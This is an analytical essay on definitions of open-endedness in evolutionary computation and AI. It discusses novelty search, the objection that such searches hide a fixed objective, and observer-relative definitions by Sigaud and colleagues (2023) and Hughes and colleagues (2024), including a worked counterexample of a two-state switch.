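# Observer-relative definitions of open-endedness, and whether they concede that a target always exists

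## The objection that every open-ended search has a target

Open-endedness is the ability of a system to produce new and interesting things indefinitely. The usual example is biological evolution, which started from single cells and has kept producing new body plans and ways of life for several billion years. Human technology, mathematics and art seem to be open-ended too. Researchers in artificial life, the field that tries to recreate life-like processes in software, hardware or chemistry, have spent decades building simulated worlds of evolving creatures. But Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) reported in *Open-endedness* that even the most sophisticated evolutionary programs stop producing new things fairly quickly.

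*Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two meanings of "end". A process may be open-ended because it does not stop, or because it has no specific objective. A roll of the dice has no objective but is over in a second. A system that has settled into a repeating cycle runs forever but has, in effect, reached an endpoint. Evolution neither stops nor aims at anything in particular. When people build open-ended systems on purpose, critics mostly dispute that the systems lack an objective, because whoever builds a search has to give it some rule for what to keep.

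### Two ways to search a maze

Much of the debate goes back to an experiment with a simulated robot in a maze. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved small neural networks to drive the robot from a starting point to a goal within a fixed time. They varied how the evolutionary algorithm scored the networks. Such an algorithm scores a population of candidates, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats.

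In one set of runs the score was closeness to the goal, $f = b - d$, where $d$ is the robot's distance from the goal when time runs out and $b$ is a constant that keeps the number positive. In the other set the score ignored the goal. It measured how far the robot's final position lay from the final positions of other robots, both those in the current population and those in an archive of earlier oddities:

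$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the robot's final position, $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest positions already on record, and dist measures distance. A robot whose $\rho$ exceeds a threshold goes into the archive, and its position no longer counts as new. A robot stuck in a corner where no robot has got stuck before can outscore one that is close to the goal. Lehman and Stanley call this method novelty search.

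The harder of the two mazes has dead ends that lead close to the goal, so a search that rewards closeness fills its population with robots stuck in them. That search solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, about the same as assigning scores at random, which solved it in 4. With every other setting the same, novelty search solved it in 39 runs, after about 35,000 trials on average.

### Novelty as an objective

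A common objection is that novelty is also an objective, though an unusual one. Lehman and Stanley (2011) answer it in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*. They write that an objective, in their field, describes an area of the search space into which evolution should go. Novelty does not specify any such area. It changes constantly because it depends on what the search has already found, and it has little to do with the experimenter's goal. They expect people to keep arguing about the word, but they object that using it for both kinds of score hides a real difference. That difference seems large enough to justify a separate term, given that novelty search succeeded in 39 runs and objective-based search in 3.

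That answers the simple version of the objection, but Wiegand (2020) gave a more careful one in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*. Lehman and Stanley found that the score favours no particular location for a single robot, whereas Wiegand considers the archive, the set of points that novelty search produces. The search's rules favour sets that spread over the whole space with distance between their points.

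The simplest admission rule lets a point into the archive only if it lies more than $\varepsilon$ away from every point already there. Any two members are then more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Only a limited number of such points fit into a bounded space, so admissions must eventually stop. If the search can reach every region, they stop only when every point of the space lies within $\varepsilon$ of some member. Mathematicians call a set with this spacing and coverage an $\varepsilon$-net. In *Desperately Searching for Something*, Bowman and Grindrod (2022) built one on the 65,536 possible strings of sixteen binary digits, with any two members differing in at least four digits, and the archive was full at 478 strings. By Lehman and Stanley's own test, an objective is an area of the search space towards which the search moves. The $\varepsilon$-nets are such an area in the space of possible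 archives.

The argument's last step fails in an unbounded space, because no finite archive can cover the whole space. Wiegand tested whether simplified versions of novelty search still settle down in an unbounded five-dimensional space, and reports that all seven versions with a separate breeding population did so within 500 generations. I put less weight on this result than on the argument itself.

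The experiments measure novelty between genomes, whereas novelty search normally compares behaviours. They also use half the largest distance in the archive to estimate how well separated its members are, although the definition depends on the smallest distance. A rising value may therefore show only that the archive is still spreading, which is what advocates of novelty search claim happens.

The distance measure may also hide an objective, because somebody has to decide what counts as behaving differently. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* points out that novelty search needs a task-specific behaviour function, and that choosing one takes prior knowledge. Lehman and Stanley agree that the measure must fit the domain. They explain that they compared final positions in the maze because reaching a certain location was what mattered, so the measure already reflected that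 interest.

It is less clear how much that choice matters, and their own variations had mixed results. Recording 200 positions along the route instead of only the last one made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into sixteen squares, so that only sixteen behaviours existed, roughly tripled the time to a solution. When they described each robot by its distance from the goal and rewarded new distances, success fell to 11 runs in 40. The worst result came from removing two walls, which had helped keep the search on interesting ground. Without them, a robot could wander into the empty space outside and keep reaching new positions indefinitely. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 runs out of 100, and rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2.

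Bowman and Grindrod, who are enthusiasts for novelty search, draw a general conclusion from Wiegand's work that the quest for novelty is itself a "meta objective", which raises the question of how anyone decided which space to search, and why. *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022) applies a similar objection to human creativity. Stanley and Lehman had used an Elvis Presley recording as an example of discovery without an objective, but the paper argues that Elvis and his band did have one, which was to record a good song. On this view, innovators have goals but state them at a much higher level than in an optimisation problem.

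Together these criticisms make up the fixed-objective objection, according to which the builders of an open-ended search keep the fixed objective but move it into the metric that defines difference, a judge who decides what is interesting, or the limits of the domain. Moving it creates a problem that is well known in the field. *OMNI* (2023), which proposes language models as judges of what is interesting, cites Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A program that maximises a novelty score may produce endless trivial solutions that differ only on the surface.

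### Three things called a target

The word "target" is ambiguous in this dispute. It can mean a goal state that the search is supposed to reach, or a selection criterion by which the search keeps some things and drops others. It can also mean a standard that somebody uses to judge the results, and this standard need not influence the search at all.

When Lehman and Stanley rewarded robots for closeness to a location in the maze, that location served as the selection criterion, the goal state and the standard of judgement, which may be why one word has seemed enough for all three. In the novelty runs, the selection criterion was $\rho$, and the goal state, if there was one, was a full archive. The maze location was only the standard of judgement. After each trial the program checked whether the robot had reached it, because the experimenters needed to know when to stop, but the check did not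 affect which robots bred.

Natural evolution selects organisms through reproduction, with no final organism to reach. People mostly admire the results for their complexity and ingenuity, but Lehman and Stanley point out that complex organisms reproduce more slowly and less efficiently than single cells. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures, the selection criterion is whatever each visitor likes.

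In the Elvis example, "a good song" is a standard of judgement, and a band that keeps what sounds good also uses it as a selection criterion. It is hardly a goal state, since nobody could have described the song before hearing it. Both sides could accept that description, and they would then disagree about little except the word "objective". Wiegand's argument holds up better under these distinctions, because Wiegand identifies a selection criterion that works on whole archives and, in a bounded space, a goal state as well.

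### When a target matters

One version of the objection is true of everything. Take any property $P$ that a system can have, and define a function that picks out the systems that have it:

$$g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ has } P \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The argument that every open-ended search has an objective works equally well for any property. Let $P$ be open-endedness, under any definition, and let $g$ be 1 for systems that have $P$ and 0 for those that don't. An open-ended system gets the highest possible value of $g$, and a person who sets out to build one is trying to maximise $g$, so by this argument there is an objective. But if $P$ is instead "has no objective", a system with no objective scores 1 and, by the same reasoning, has an objective.

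Pointing out that a system has a target is therefore uninformative. A critic also has to say what the target does, and the arguments over novelty search suggest four questions: whether the target is fixed beforehand, whether it steers the system, whether it limits what can appear, and whose target it is.

A search looks closed when its standard is fixed beforehand, since nothing remains to do once the search has met it. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats a task as akin to an objective that somebody outside the system might define in advance. In novelty search, the formula for $\rho$ never changes, but its values change whenever the archive grows, so the same robot can score well in one generation and badly in a later one. *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, by Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, describes the method as promoting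 novelty "instead of pursuing a static objective", and "static" is the right property to rule out. Still, a changing criterion can produce quite stable behaviour over time. The theoretical study *Novelty search* asserts that the method behaves like uniform random search in the long run.

Whether the standard steers the search matters because deception and Goodhart's law arise only if it does. If nothing inside the system uses the standard, a bad one gives a bad description of the results but does no other damage.

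Limits on a search vary in strength. When only final positions count, two robots that reach the same spot by different routes are treated as the same behaviour, so the second route is not rewarded, though it may still turn up by accident. A wall is a stronger limit because it makes some behaviours impossible.

The choice of measure shows whose standard the search uses. Lehman and Stanley wanted maze robots that get to places, so they compared the robots' final positions. For a two-legged walking robot, they were interested in the pattern over time, so they compared its position at one-second intervals. Someone with other interests would have run a different search under the same name.

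### Observers

In Lehman and Stanley's maze, the search can keep producing robots that stop in very slightly new places long after it has found the goal. They admit that a human observer would find this underwhelming. Stanley and colleagues later accepted that whether something is appreciated as an innovation may depend on the viewpoint. For example, bicycle gears look like an innovation only in a world with hills and to people who care about getting up them.

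The idea is older than either text. Around 1990 the theorist Peter Cariani proposed defining emergence as behaviour that departs from an observer's model of a system, so that the observer needs a new model. In 1994 the physicist James Crutchfield distinguished patterns that only an observer outside a system notices from patterns that some part of the system detects and uses. A related distinction is between an external observer, who judges a system's output without influencing the system, and a proxy observer, which is inside the system and often acts on behalf of someone outside. The proxy observer's judgements determine what the system makes next.

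Banzhaf and colleagues applied the idea to novelty. They hold that nobody can make sense of novelty without a model of the system. Suppose that a species splits in two. The split is new to a biologist whose model contains only the old species and has to be revised, but not to one who already had a model of the system after the split.

Definitions of open-endedness since 2023 include an observer. The most prominent comes from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), a position paper by Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It defines a system as open-ended when its output stays both new and learnable for an observer. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) argues that open-endedness therefore requires a notion of what the observer finds interesting, and that a machine exploring without a fixed goal has to apply that notion by itself.

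This sounds like an admission, and *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) comes closer still to making one. Its method searches through simulated worlds and passes their images through a vision-language model, a neural network trained on pictures and text, which turns each image into a list of numbers. Write $v_T(\theta)$ for the numbers that describe a world with settings $\theta$ at time $T$. The method looks for

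$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_T\Big[\max_{T' < T}\,\langle v_T(\theta),\, v_{T'}(\theta)\rangle\Big]$$

The angle brackets denote similarity. For each moment, the formula finds the most similar earlier image, and the search favors worlds where this similarity is low on average. The paper acknowledges that this "outsources the subjectivity of measuring open-endedness" to the function that turns images into numbers, which "embodies the observer". The search therefore has an explicit objective, and the network determines what counts as different. But this objective affects only the choice among worlds. Events within a given world follow that world's own rules, which don't depend on the network.

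One could argue that observer-relative definitions concede the fixed-objective objection, because if "open-ended" means new to an observer, then the observer's standard is a target. Neither Wiegand nor Bowman and Grindrod made this argument. They were writing about novelty search before the definitions of 2023 and 2024 appeared, so the argument has to be pieced together from the two sets of texts. In this simple form, it only reintroduces the function $g$. It is stronger where the observer's standard is fixed, steers the system or limits what can appear, and the definitions differ on those points.

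## An observer who only has to find something new: Sigaud and colleagues, 2023

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) give the least demanding of these definitions in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. They work on robots and programs that learn as children do, and they wanted to define the term "open-ended learning". More than 200 machine-learning papers used it in 2022, but very few defined it, and researchers did not agree on how it differed from related terms such as "continual learning" and "lifelong learning".

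Their definition fits in a sentence. For a given observer, a process is open-ended if, however long it has already run, it will later generate a token that this observer considers new:

$$\forall t\;\;\exists t' > t:\ \text{at } t' \text{ the process generates a token that is new to the observer}$$

A token can be anything the process produces. In a simulation of evolution, the tokens might be the creatures' bodies. In machine learning, they might be policies (the rules by which an agent acts), the paths an agent takes, or the goals it pursues. Tokens can repeat, and the gaps between new ones can be any length. A process that produces a new token after a day, then after a year, then after a century still qualifies, as long as it always eventually produces another new one.

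A token is new if the observer finds it different enough from every earlier token. Another observer may find the same token too similar to an earlier one. Sigaud and colleagues allow the observer to be a person who cannot explain their judgements, or an algorithm with some built-in measure of novelty. So the rule that decides which points enter the archive in novelty search would qualify as an observer.

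### One property instead of a bundle

Earlier attempts to define open-ended learning had tied it to a long list of properties, such as autonomy, curiosity and the ability to form abstractions. Sigaud and colleagues found only one earlier paper with a clear and explicit definition, by Doncieux and others in 2018. Four of the eight people who wrote the new definition had also worked on that paper. The 2018 definition required an agent to build a suitable representation of each task it meets, with a set of states and actions specific to that task, while the task's reward came from outside the agent.

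They now reject that definition for two reasons. First, designers cannot write reward functions in advance for tasks that nobody can foresee. Second, forming abstractions may well help an agent, but it is not obvious that an agent must form them to keep learning forever. A list of desirable properties does not identify the one that makes learning open-ended, so they isolate a single property and leave the others for people to add.

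A longer list of requirements might not have kept out trivial systems either. Hintze (2019) presented a simple evolving program and claimed that it met every requirement proposed for open-ended evolution. He concluded that researchers should define complexity and diversity properly and stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake. Taylor (2020) replied to him in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*.

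The single property separates open-ended learning from continual learning, at least as Abel and colleagues defined it in 2023. In their framework, a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents never settle on one policy. Such an agent could switch among the same five policies forever. A short proof shows that this is not enough for open-ended learning under the new definition.

Let $|\mathsf{Tok}_t|$ be the number of distinct tokens that the process has generated up to time $t$. By definition, there is a later time $t'$ at which a new token appears. It differs from all the earlier ones, so

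$$|\mathsf{Tok}_{t'}| \ge |\mathsf{Tok}_t| + 1.$$

The same argument applies from $t'$ onwards. After $N$ rounds the process has generated at least $|\mathsf{Tok}_t| + N$ distinct tokens. $N$ can be any whole number, so the total has no upper bound.

The proof also rules out some observers. An observer who told maze robots apart only by which of Lehman and Stanley's sixteen squares each robot stopped in could find something new at most sixteen times, so no process would be open-ended to that observer.

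### Counting and speeding up

An infinite supply of distinct tokens is easy to arrange, and Sigaud and colleagues give two examples themselves. Both come from goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and the reward depends on which goal it is currently pursuing. The reward function has the form

$$R: H_t \times G \to \mathbb{R},$$

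so it takes the history of what the agent has seen and done, $H_t$, together with a goal from the set $G$, and returns a number. A learning problem of this kind is open-ended if an open-ended process generates the goals.

In one example, the goal is to count from 1 to $N$, and $N$ keeps growing. In the other, a physical agent has to travel at a target speed, which keeps rising towards the agent's maximum but never reaches it. There are infinitely many whole numbers, and infinitely many speeds below any limit, so both problems are open-ended to a naive observer.

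*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) describes a similar problem for definitions based on complexity. Suppose that a string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Only finitely many strings fall below any given level of complexity, so a program that does nothing but print every string in order must keep reaching more complex ones, and therefore counts as open-ended.

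### A stricter observer

One way to exclude such cases is to restrict what an observer may call new. Sigaud and colleagues suggest that a demanding observer might require tokens to be "substantially new" or "interestingly new".

This works well for the speeds. Suppose the agent's top speed is 10 metres per second and each target halves the remaining gap, so that the $n$th target is $v_n = 10(1 - 2^{-n})$. The targets are 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on. An observer who ignores differences of 0.1 metres per second or less accepts the first six. The seventh, about 9.92, is too close to the sixth, about 9.84, and every later target is also too close to the one before it. So neither this observer nor any other with a threshold above zero finds the process open-ended.

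Counting is harder to exclude. If the goal jumps from ten to a hundred to a thousand, the gaps between goals eventually exceed any threshold. An observer needs a different kind of standard to reject counting, such as requiring that a new goal call for a new skill.

Banzhaf and colleagues had already worked out a standard of that kind. As *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) explains, they distinguish variation, which fits an existing model of the system, from innovation, which changes the model, and transformation, which changes the concepts used to build it. They do not count variation towards open-endedness. On a natural reading, a larger $N$ is variation, because a model of counting already allows for any number.

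But Sigaud and colleagues don't adopt this standard or any other, so whether counting is open-ended depends entirely on what the observer means by "interestingly". The definition gives no reason to prefer an observer who is bored by numbers to one who is not. The suggestion gives the right answer only when the observer already has the right standard, which most people would expect a definition of open-endedness to supply. They do say openly, though, that they are offering an elementary property to build on, and that it falls short of what researchers in their field usually have in mind.

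### Generating the goal spaces

Their other suggestion is to move from what they call a first-order problem to a second-order one. In a first-order problem, all the goals come from one goal space, such as the whole numbers or the possible speeds. In a second-order problem, one open-ended process generates new goal spaces, and another generates goals within each. An agent might begin with places to reach, then move to objects to stack and then to tunes to play.

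Sigaud and colleagues took the idea from *Meta-Diversity Search in Complex Systems, A Recipe for Artificial Open-Endedness?* (Etcheverry, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which describes a program built to discover new structures in Minecraft, a video game made of blocks. The structures grow on a three-dimensional grid according to simple local rules. A neural network learns to compress each structure into a short list of numbers, and the program searches for structures whose numbers differ. When the network stops improving at reconstructing structures from their numbers, the program freezes it, sorts new structures into clusters and trains a new network for each cluster. Each network provides another space in which to look for differences.

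The search therefore no longer relies on the single distance measure of ordinary novelty search. But Etcheverry and colleagues acknowledge that no single "interesting" kind of diversity is the true one, and that the engineer's choice of training and clustering methods strongly affects which kinds the program searches for. They also propose that a user could steer the program towards preferred kinds with a little feedback.

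A supply of new goal spaces doesn't guarantee anything interesting either. Counting in ones could be one goal space, counting in twos the next, then counting in threes, and so on. There are infinitely many spaces with infinitely many goals in each, and the result is about as dull as before. Sigaud and colleagues admit that second-order problems can still produce a "trivial diversity of goal spaces" and that further conditions are necessary, but they do not state them. Both processes in a second-order problem have to be open-ended, and a process is open-ended only to some observer, so an observer still has to decide whether counting in threes is a new space.

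### Why nobody can wait long enough

Even with an agreed observer, the property is hard to test, because it concerns an infinite future and no finite record can settle whether a process has it. A process may produce something new after a thousand years of producing nothing new, and any new thing it produces may be the last.

Real agents also have finite lives. A process with a very large but finite number of goals is not open-ended, but an agent may wear out long before the goals run out, in which case it never observes the difference.

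Sigaud and colleagues discuss two practical substitutes. One is a test that Cartoni and Baldassarre proposed in 2018, which divides an agent's life into two phases. In the first, which is very long, the agent explores an environment with no external rewards or goals. In the second, the experimenters give it tasks chosen at random from the same environment and measure how well it does. The test shows how much the agent has learned and allows comparisons between agents, but the authors concede that it does not measure open-endedness itself.

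The alternative is to plot how many new goals the agent has found over time and extrapolate. The agent is open-ended if the curve keeps rising, even logarithmically, but not if it levels off at a constant. A logarithmic curve rises so slowly, however, that an experimenter could easily mistake it for one that levels off. If the number of new goals equals the natural logarithm of the number of steps, the agent has found about 14 after a million steps and only about 21 after a billion. Somebody also has to judge whether each goal is new, so the method still depends on the observer and the unstated standard.

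### Where an agent's goals come from

The observer in this definition does not choose the agent's goals. Sigaud and colleagues treat the origin of those goals separately and distinguish three kinds of agent. An extrinsic agent receives its goals from outside, usually from the environment. An autotelic agent generates all of its goals itself. A teachable agent generates its own goals, but other agents or people can influence them through demonstrations, instructions or feedback.

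The goal generator does steer the agent, and the designers of an autotelic agent have to decide how. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), a method for agents built on language models, the agent estimates how good it is at each goal now and how good it was earlier. The size of the change is its learning progress on that goal. The agent practises goals in proportion to this progress, so it stops practising those it has mastered and those on which it isn't improving. The agent selects its own goals, using a criterion its designers chose.

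*Is this machine playing?* (2026) makes the point about such methods in general: "an engineered signal or generator still defines developmental progress". This is the fixed-objective objection again, and here it seems correct, because somebody fixed learning progress as the selection criterion beforehand. But the objection applies to the goal generator, and an observer who finds a *MAGELLAN* agent's behaviour endlessly new, or tedious, has no effect on what the agent practises.

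Some of the same researchers later tried to give people more influence over the goals. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for robots that learn on their own but concentrate on skills that serve their designers and users. In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025), a person tells a robot what they want, a language model picks out the relevant objects in the scene, and the robot favours those objects when it explores. If the same person also judges whether the robot keeps doing new things, only their stated purpose steers the robot, not that judgement.

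The definition does not require the agent to succeed at its goals either. An agent that receives an ever larger $N$ but never learns to count still satisfies it. Sigaud and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it does not require any progress. Zhu and Van Roy later made this limitation the starting point for a rival definition in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026).

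### Whether this observer's standard is a target

The definition leaves open whether the observer's standard is fixed beforehand. The observer could be an algorithm that always applies the same distance rule, or a person who tires of numbers after the first hundred. It could even be someone who lowers the standard whenever the output gets dull. Even under a fixed rule, whether a token counts as new depends on what came before it, as in novelty search.

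The observer's standard does not steer the process, which would run the same way without the observer. An engineer can use the same algorithm's outputs to decide what the process keeps. The algorithm then becomes a proxy observer, and its standard is a selection criterion as well as a standard of judgement. The definition does not require this design.

For the same reason, the standard does not limit what the process can produce. An observer can refuse to count a token as new but cannot stop it from appearing. To be called open-ended, the process must produce an unlimited number of tokens that this observer can tell apart, but this requirement only determines whether the label applies.

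The standard can be any observer's, so two people can watch the same process, disagree about whether it is open-ended, and both be right. Accepting this definition therefore means conceding to the critics only that somebody judges the results. The drawback is that even counting qualifies as open-ended if the observer finds each new number novel. The 2024 definition is stricter because it also requires that the observer be able to learn from what the system produces.

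## An observer who must be surprised and must learn: Hughes and colleagues, 2024

Under the 2023 definition, a system that counts forever qualifies as open-ended. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if it keeps producing novel artifacts, meaning ones that are hard for an observer to predict, and if the observer gets better at predicting them by studying earlier ones. They wanted to make precise a remark by the artificial-life researcher Lisa Soros that an open-ended system surprises us in ways that make sense afterwards.

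### Two conditions on prediction

A system $S$ produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \ldots$. After seeing the first $t$ of them, an observer has a statistical model $\hat{X}_t$ that can predict any later artifact $X_T$. A loss $\ell(\hat{X}_t, X_T)$, abbreviated $\ell(t,T)$, scores the prediction, and a higher loss means a worse prediction. Because the system may be partly random, the conditions compare expected losses, written $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. An experimenter could estimate these by averaging over identical copies of the system.

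The system displays novelty if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T \text{ with } \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

If we freeze the observer's knowledge at any time $t$, every later artifact must eventually be followed by another that the frozen observer would predict worse. Hughes and colleagues compare this to the economist Shackle's idea of "potential surprise", which is how surprised someone would be by an event if they still saw the world as they do today.

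The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Here the artifact being predicted is fixed, and the observer sees more of the history. Each additional artifact it sees must improve its prediction of every later artifact.

Novelty is much easier to satisfy than learnability, because it needs only one harder-to-predict artifact somewhere in the future, whereas a single unhelpful artifact breaks learnability. The paper's informal example is a research student who follows another laboratory's publications. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder and contemporary particle physics harder still. The work is learnable if reading the earlier publications helps the student predict the later ones. Taken literally, the formula requires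 each publication to help with all the later ones, and few real laboratories are that consistent. The paper calls this notion of learnability "rather strict".

Counting fails both conditions once the observer has worked out the rule. The observer then predicts every number perfectly, so the loss is zero for all of them and can neither rise nor fall.

### A mouse, a student, an alien and two televisions

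Hughes and colleagues show how much depends on the observer by imagining a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but could never grasp the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering would find them both novel and learnable, so for the student the system is open-ended. A superintelligent alien with far more knowledge of aerospace might find nothing novel, though it could still understand the designs.

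The formula gives a stricter result for the alien than that description suggests. Learnability requires the observer to keep improving. If the alien already predicts every design, its loss can't fall any further, so the system isn't learnable for it either.

Hughes and colleagues use two examples of noisy televisions to argue that the definition needs both novelty and learnability. The first television shows uniform random noise. It is learnable because an observer can learn the statistics of the noise. But once the observer's model matches those statistics, the television is no longer novel, because the only uncertainty left is aleatoric, meaning randomness that no amount of learning removes.

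In fact, novelty fails earlier than this, from the first frame. All frames come from the same distribution, so an observer frozen at any time has no reason to predict one later frame differently from another. The expected loss is therefore the same for every later frame and never rises, even for an observer who has barely begun to learn.

On the second television, someone regularly switches to a random channel. The observer may find each channel novel, but the old channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history generally doesn't help the observer predict it.

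Whether this television counts as novel depends on what the average covers. If it covers the choice of channels as well as the noise, all the channels after the next switch look equally hard in advance, and the expected loss is flat again. If it covers only the noise, so that every copy of the system runs through the same channels, a harder channel can always turn up later. Hughes and colleagues claim only that the observer "may" experience novelty.

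Hughes and colleagues extend the argument about uniform noise to foundation models, large networks trained on huge collections of text and images. They argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset cannot be endlessly novel to an observer who can model that dataset, because the observer eventually has nothing left to learn.

### Finite and infinite horizons

No real observer watches forever, so the definition also has a finite version. An observer has a time horizon $\tau$, and a system is finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions for $t$ and $T$ below $\tau$. It is infinitely open-ended if it meets them however large $\tau$ becomes.

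The paper's example is AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants. A human who watches it train sees new abilities appear for about a month. After that, novelty starts to level off because the tasks aren't rich enough and the agent's neural network isn't large enough. AdA is therefore finitely open-ended, with a horizon of about one month.

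Open-endedness can also end because of the observer's limits. A person who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles will eventually fill their memory and begin to forget. Once they have forgotten what a derivative is, they will find an article on the chain rule harder than they would have earlier, so a longer reading history no longer helps and learnability fails.

The finite version needs a generous reading. Novelty requires that for every artifact there is a later one that is harder to predict. No system qualifies if the later artifact must also fall within the horizon, because the last artifact before the horizon has no successor there. If the later artifact may fall beyond the horizon, the observer never sees it. Presumably novelty is meant to last until somewhere near the horizon.

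### A switch that satisfies the formula

The following example does not come from the literature. A switch has two positions, left and right, and flips with probability 0.1 at every tick. The artifact at each tick is the switch's position. The observer knows this rule and watches the switch. The loss is log loss, a standard score equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the observer assigned to what happened. A prediction with 90% confidence has a loss of 0.15 bits if it is right and 3.32 bits if it is wrong.

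Let $q_k$ be the chance that, $k$ ticks after the observer's last look, the switch is on the opposite side from where the observer saw it. It can be there one tick later either because it was there and stayed, or because it wasn't and flipped:

$$q_{k+1} = 0.9\,q_k + 0.1\,(1-q_k), \qquad q_0 = 0.$$

The solution is $q_k = (1 - 0.8^k)/2$. The observer gives the opposite side a probability of $q_k$, so the expected loss is

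$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,t+k)] = -q_k \log_2 q_k - (1-q_k)\log_2 (1-q_k).$$

| Ticks ahead | Chance of the opposite side | Expected loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 34% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.99 |

The chance $q_k$ rises towards one half without ever reaching it, and the expected loss rises with it towards 1 bit. The novelty condition holds because, for any later tick $T$, the frozen observer's expected loss is slightly higher at $T' = T+1$. The learnability condition holds because an observer who looked until $t'$ is fewer ticks away from $T$ than one who stopped earlier, at $t$, and so has a smaller expected loss. Both conditions hold at all times, so the switch is infinitely open-ended for this observer, although it only ever produces two artifacts.

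For an observer who keeps watching, the chance of a flip is 10% at every tick, and the expected loss on the next position is always 0.47 bits. Prediction gets harder only for an imaginary observer who has stopped looking. A longer history helps only because it includes more recent information, and the observer learns nothing about how switches work. The formula cannot distinguish learning from having more recent information, because in this setting a longer history is always a more recent one.

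The definition allows an observer to know this much at the start, because it restricts only the loss, and Hughes and colleagues expect observers to differ in prior knowledge. The example also works if the observer knows only that the flip rate lies between zero and one half, and has to learn it by watching. Both conditions still hold if the average is taken over the possible rates, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each one is.

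According to the paper, taking the expectation "collapses" aleatoric uncertainty, but averaging doesn't remove randomness. An observer predicting a fair coin still has an average loss of 1 bit per toss. Uniform noise fails the novelty condition because the expected loss is the same at every distance. The switch's randomness accumulates with distance, so it meets the condition.

This also weakens the argument about foundation models. A process can satisfy the formula even if it follows a fixed rule that the observer knows completely. The argument works when a model produces its outputs independently, but not always when each output depends on the one before.

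The 2023 definition by Sigaud and colleagues excludes the switch, because it requires infinitely many distinct tokens and the switch has only two. The switch can satisfy the 2024 definition, so that definition is not simply stricter, even though counting can satisfy only the 2023 one. Hughes and colleagues probably wouldn't want to include the switch either, since they remark that a learner who cycles among a set of strategies need not accumulate novelty.

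No published work seems to contain a counterexample of this kind. Zhu and Van Roy come closest, objecting that novelty and learnability do not show whether an agent is getting better at what it does. Others have adopted the formula unchanged. *ROTATE* (2025), which presents a method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, restates the formula and argues that the method satisfies it.

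Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, also adopt the definition and add that the average covers randomness in the observer. They infer from the novelty condition that open-ended systems are intrinsically unpredictable, which makes harmful outcomes difficult to anticipate. That may be true of the systems they have in mind, but it doesn't follow from the formula alone. Nobody can predict the switch's position a thousand ticks from now, but it has only two positions, and we can check today that both are safe.

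### Ways to exclude the switch

An obvious repair is to require a minimum gap. The later artifact would have to be harder by at least some fixed amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T \text{ with } \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] \ge \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] + \varepsilon.$$

With a gap of 0.1 bits, the switch fails five ticks ahead. The loss there is 0.92 bits, and no later tick can have a loss of 1.02 bits.

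Requiring the expected loss to grow without bound is equivalent. Repeated increases of a fixed size eventually pass any bound, and a loss that passes every bound must eventually rise by any given amount. This requirement also restores part of the 2023 definition. An observer with the right probabilities expects to lose at most $\log_2 n$ bits on a choice among $n$ artifacts, so its expected loss can grow without bound only if there are infinitely many artifacts.

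But the repaired definition still admits a random walk. For example, a counter might go up or down by one at each tick, depending on a coin toss. An observer who knows the rule expects a loss of about 4.4 bits when predicting its position 100 ticks ahead and about 7.7 bits at 10,000 ticks, and the expected loss keeps growing without limit. Seeing a more recent position always reduces it. The walk therefore satisfies both conditions even with the gap in place, though most people would find it about as uninteresting as counting.

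An appendix to the paper contains a better repair, though Hughes and colleagues offer it for a different purpose. They suggest subtracting an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty from the loss, because experimenters can only estimate the expectation. For an observer who knows how the switch works, all the uncertainty is aleatoric, so subtracting it leaves zero at every distance and both conditions fail. They fail for the random walk in the same way.

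Even an observer who has not yet learned the flip rate would not find the switch open-ended. Not knowing the rate increases their loss on short-range forecasts, but the best long-range forecast is close to fifty-fifty whatever the rate, so the extra loss shrinks toward zero as they forecast further ahead.

Banzhaf and colleagues would also exclude the switch, because each flip is only variation in their sense.

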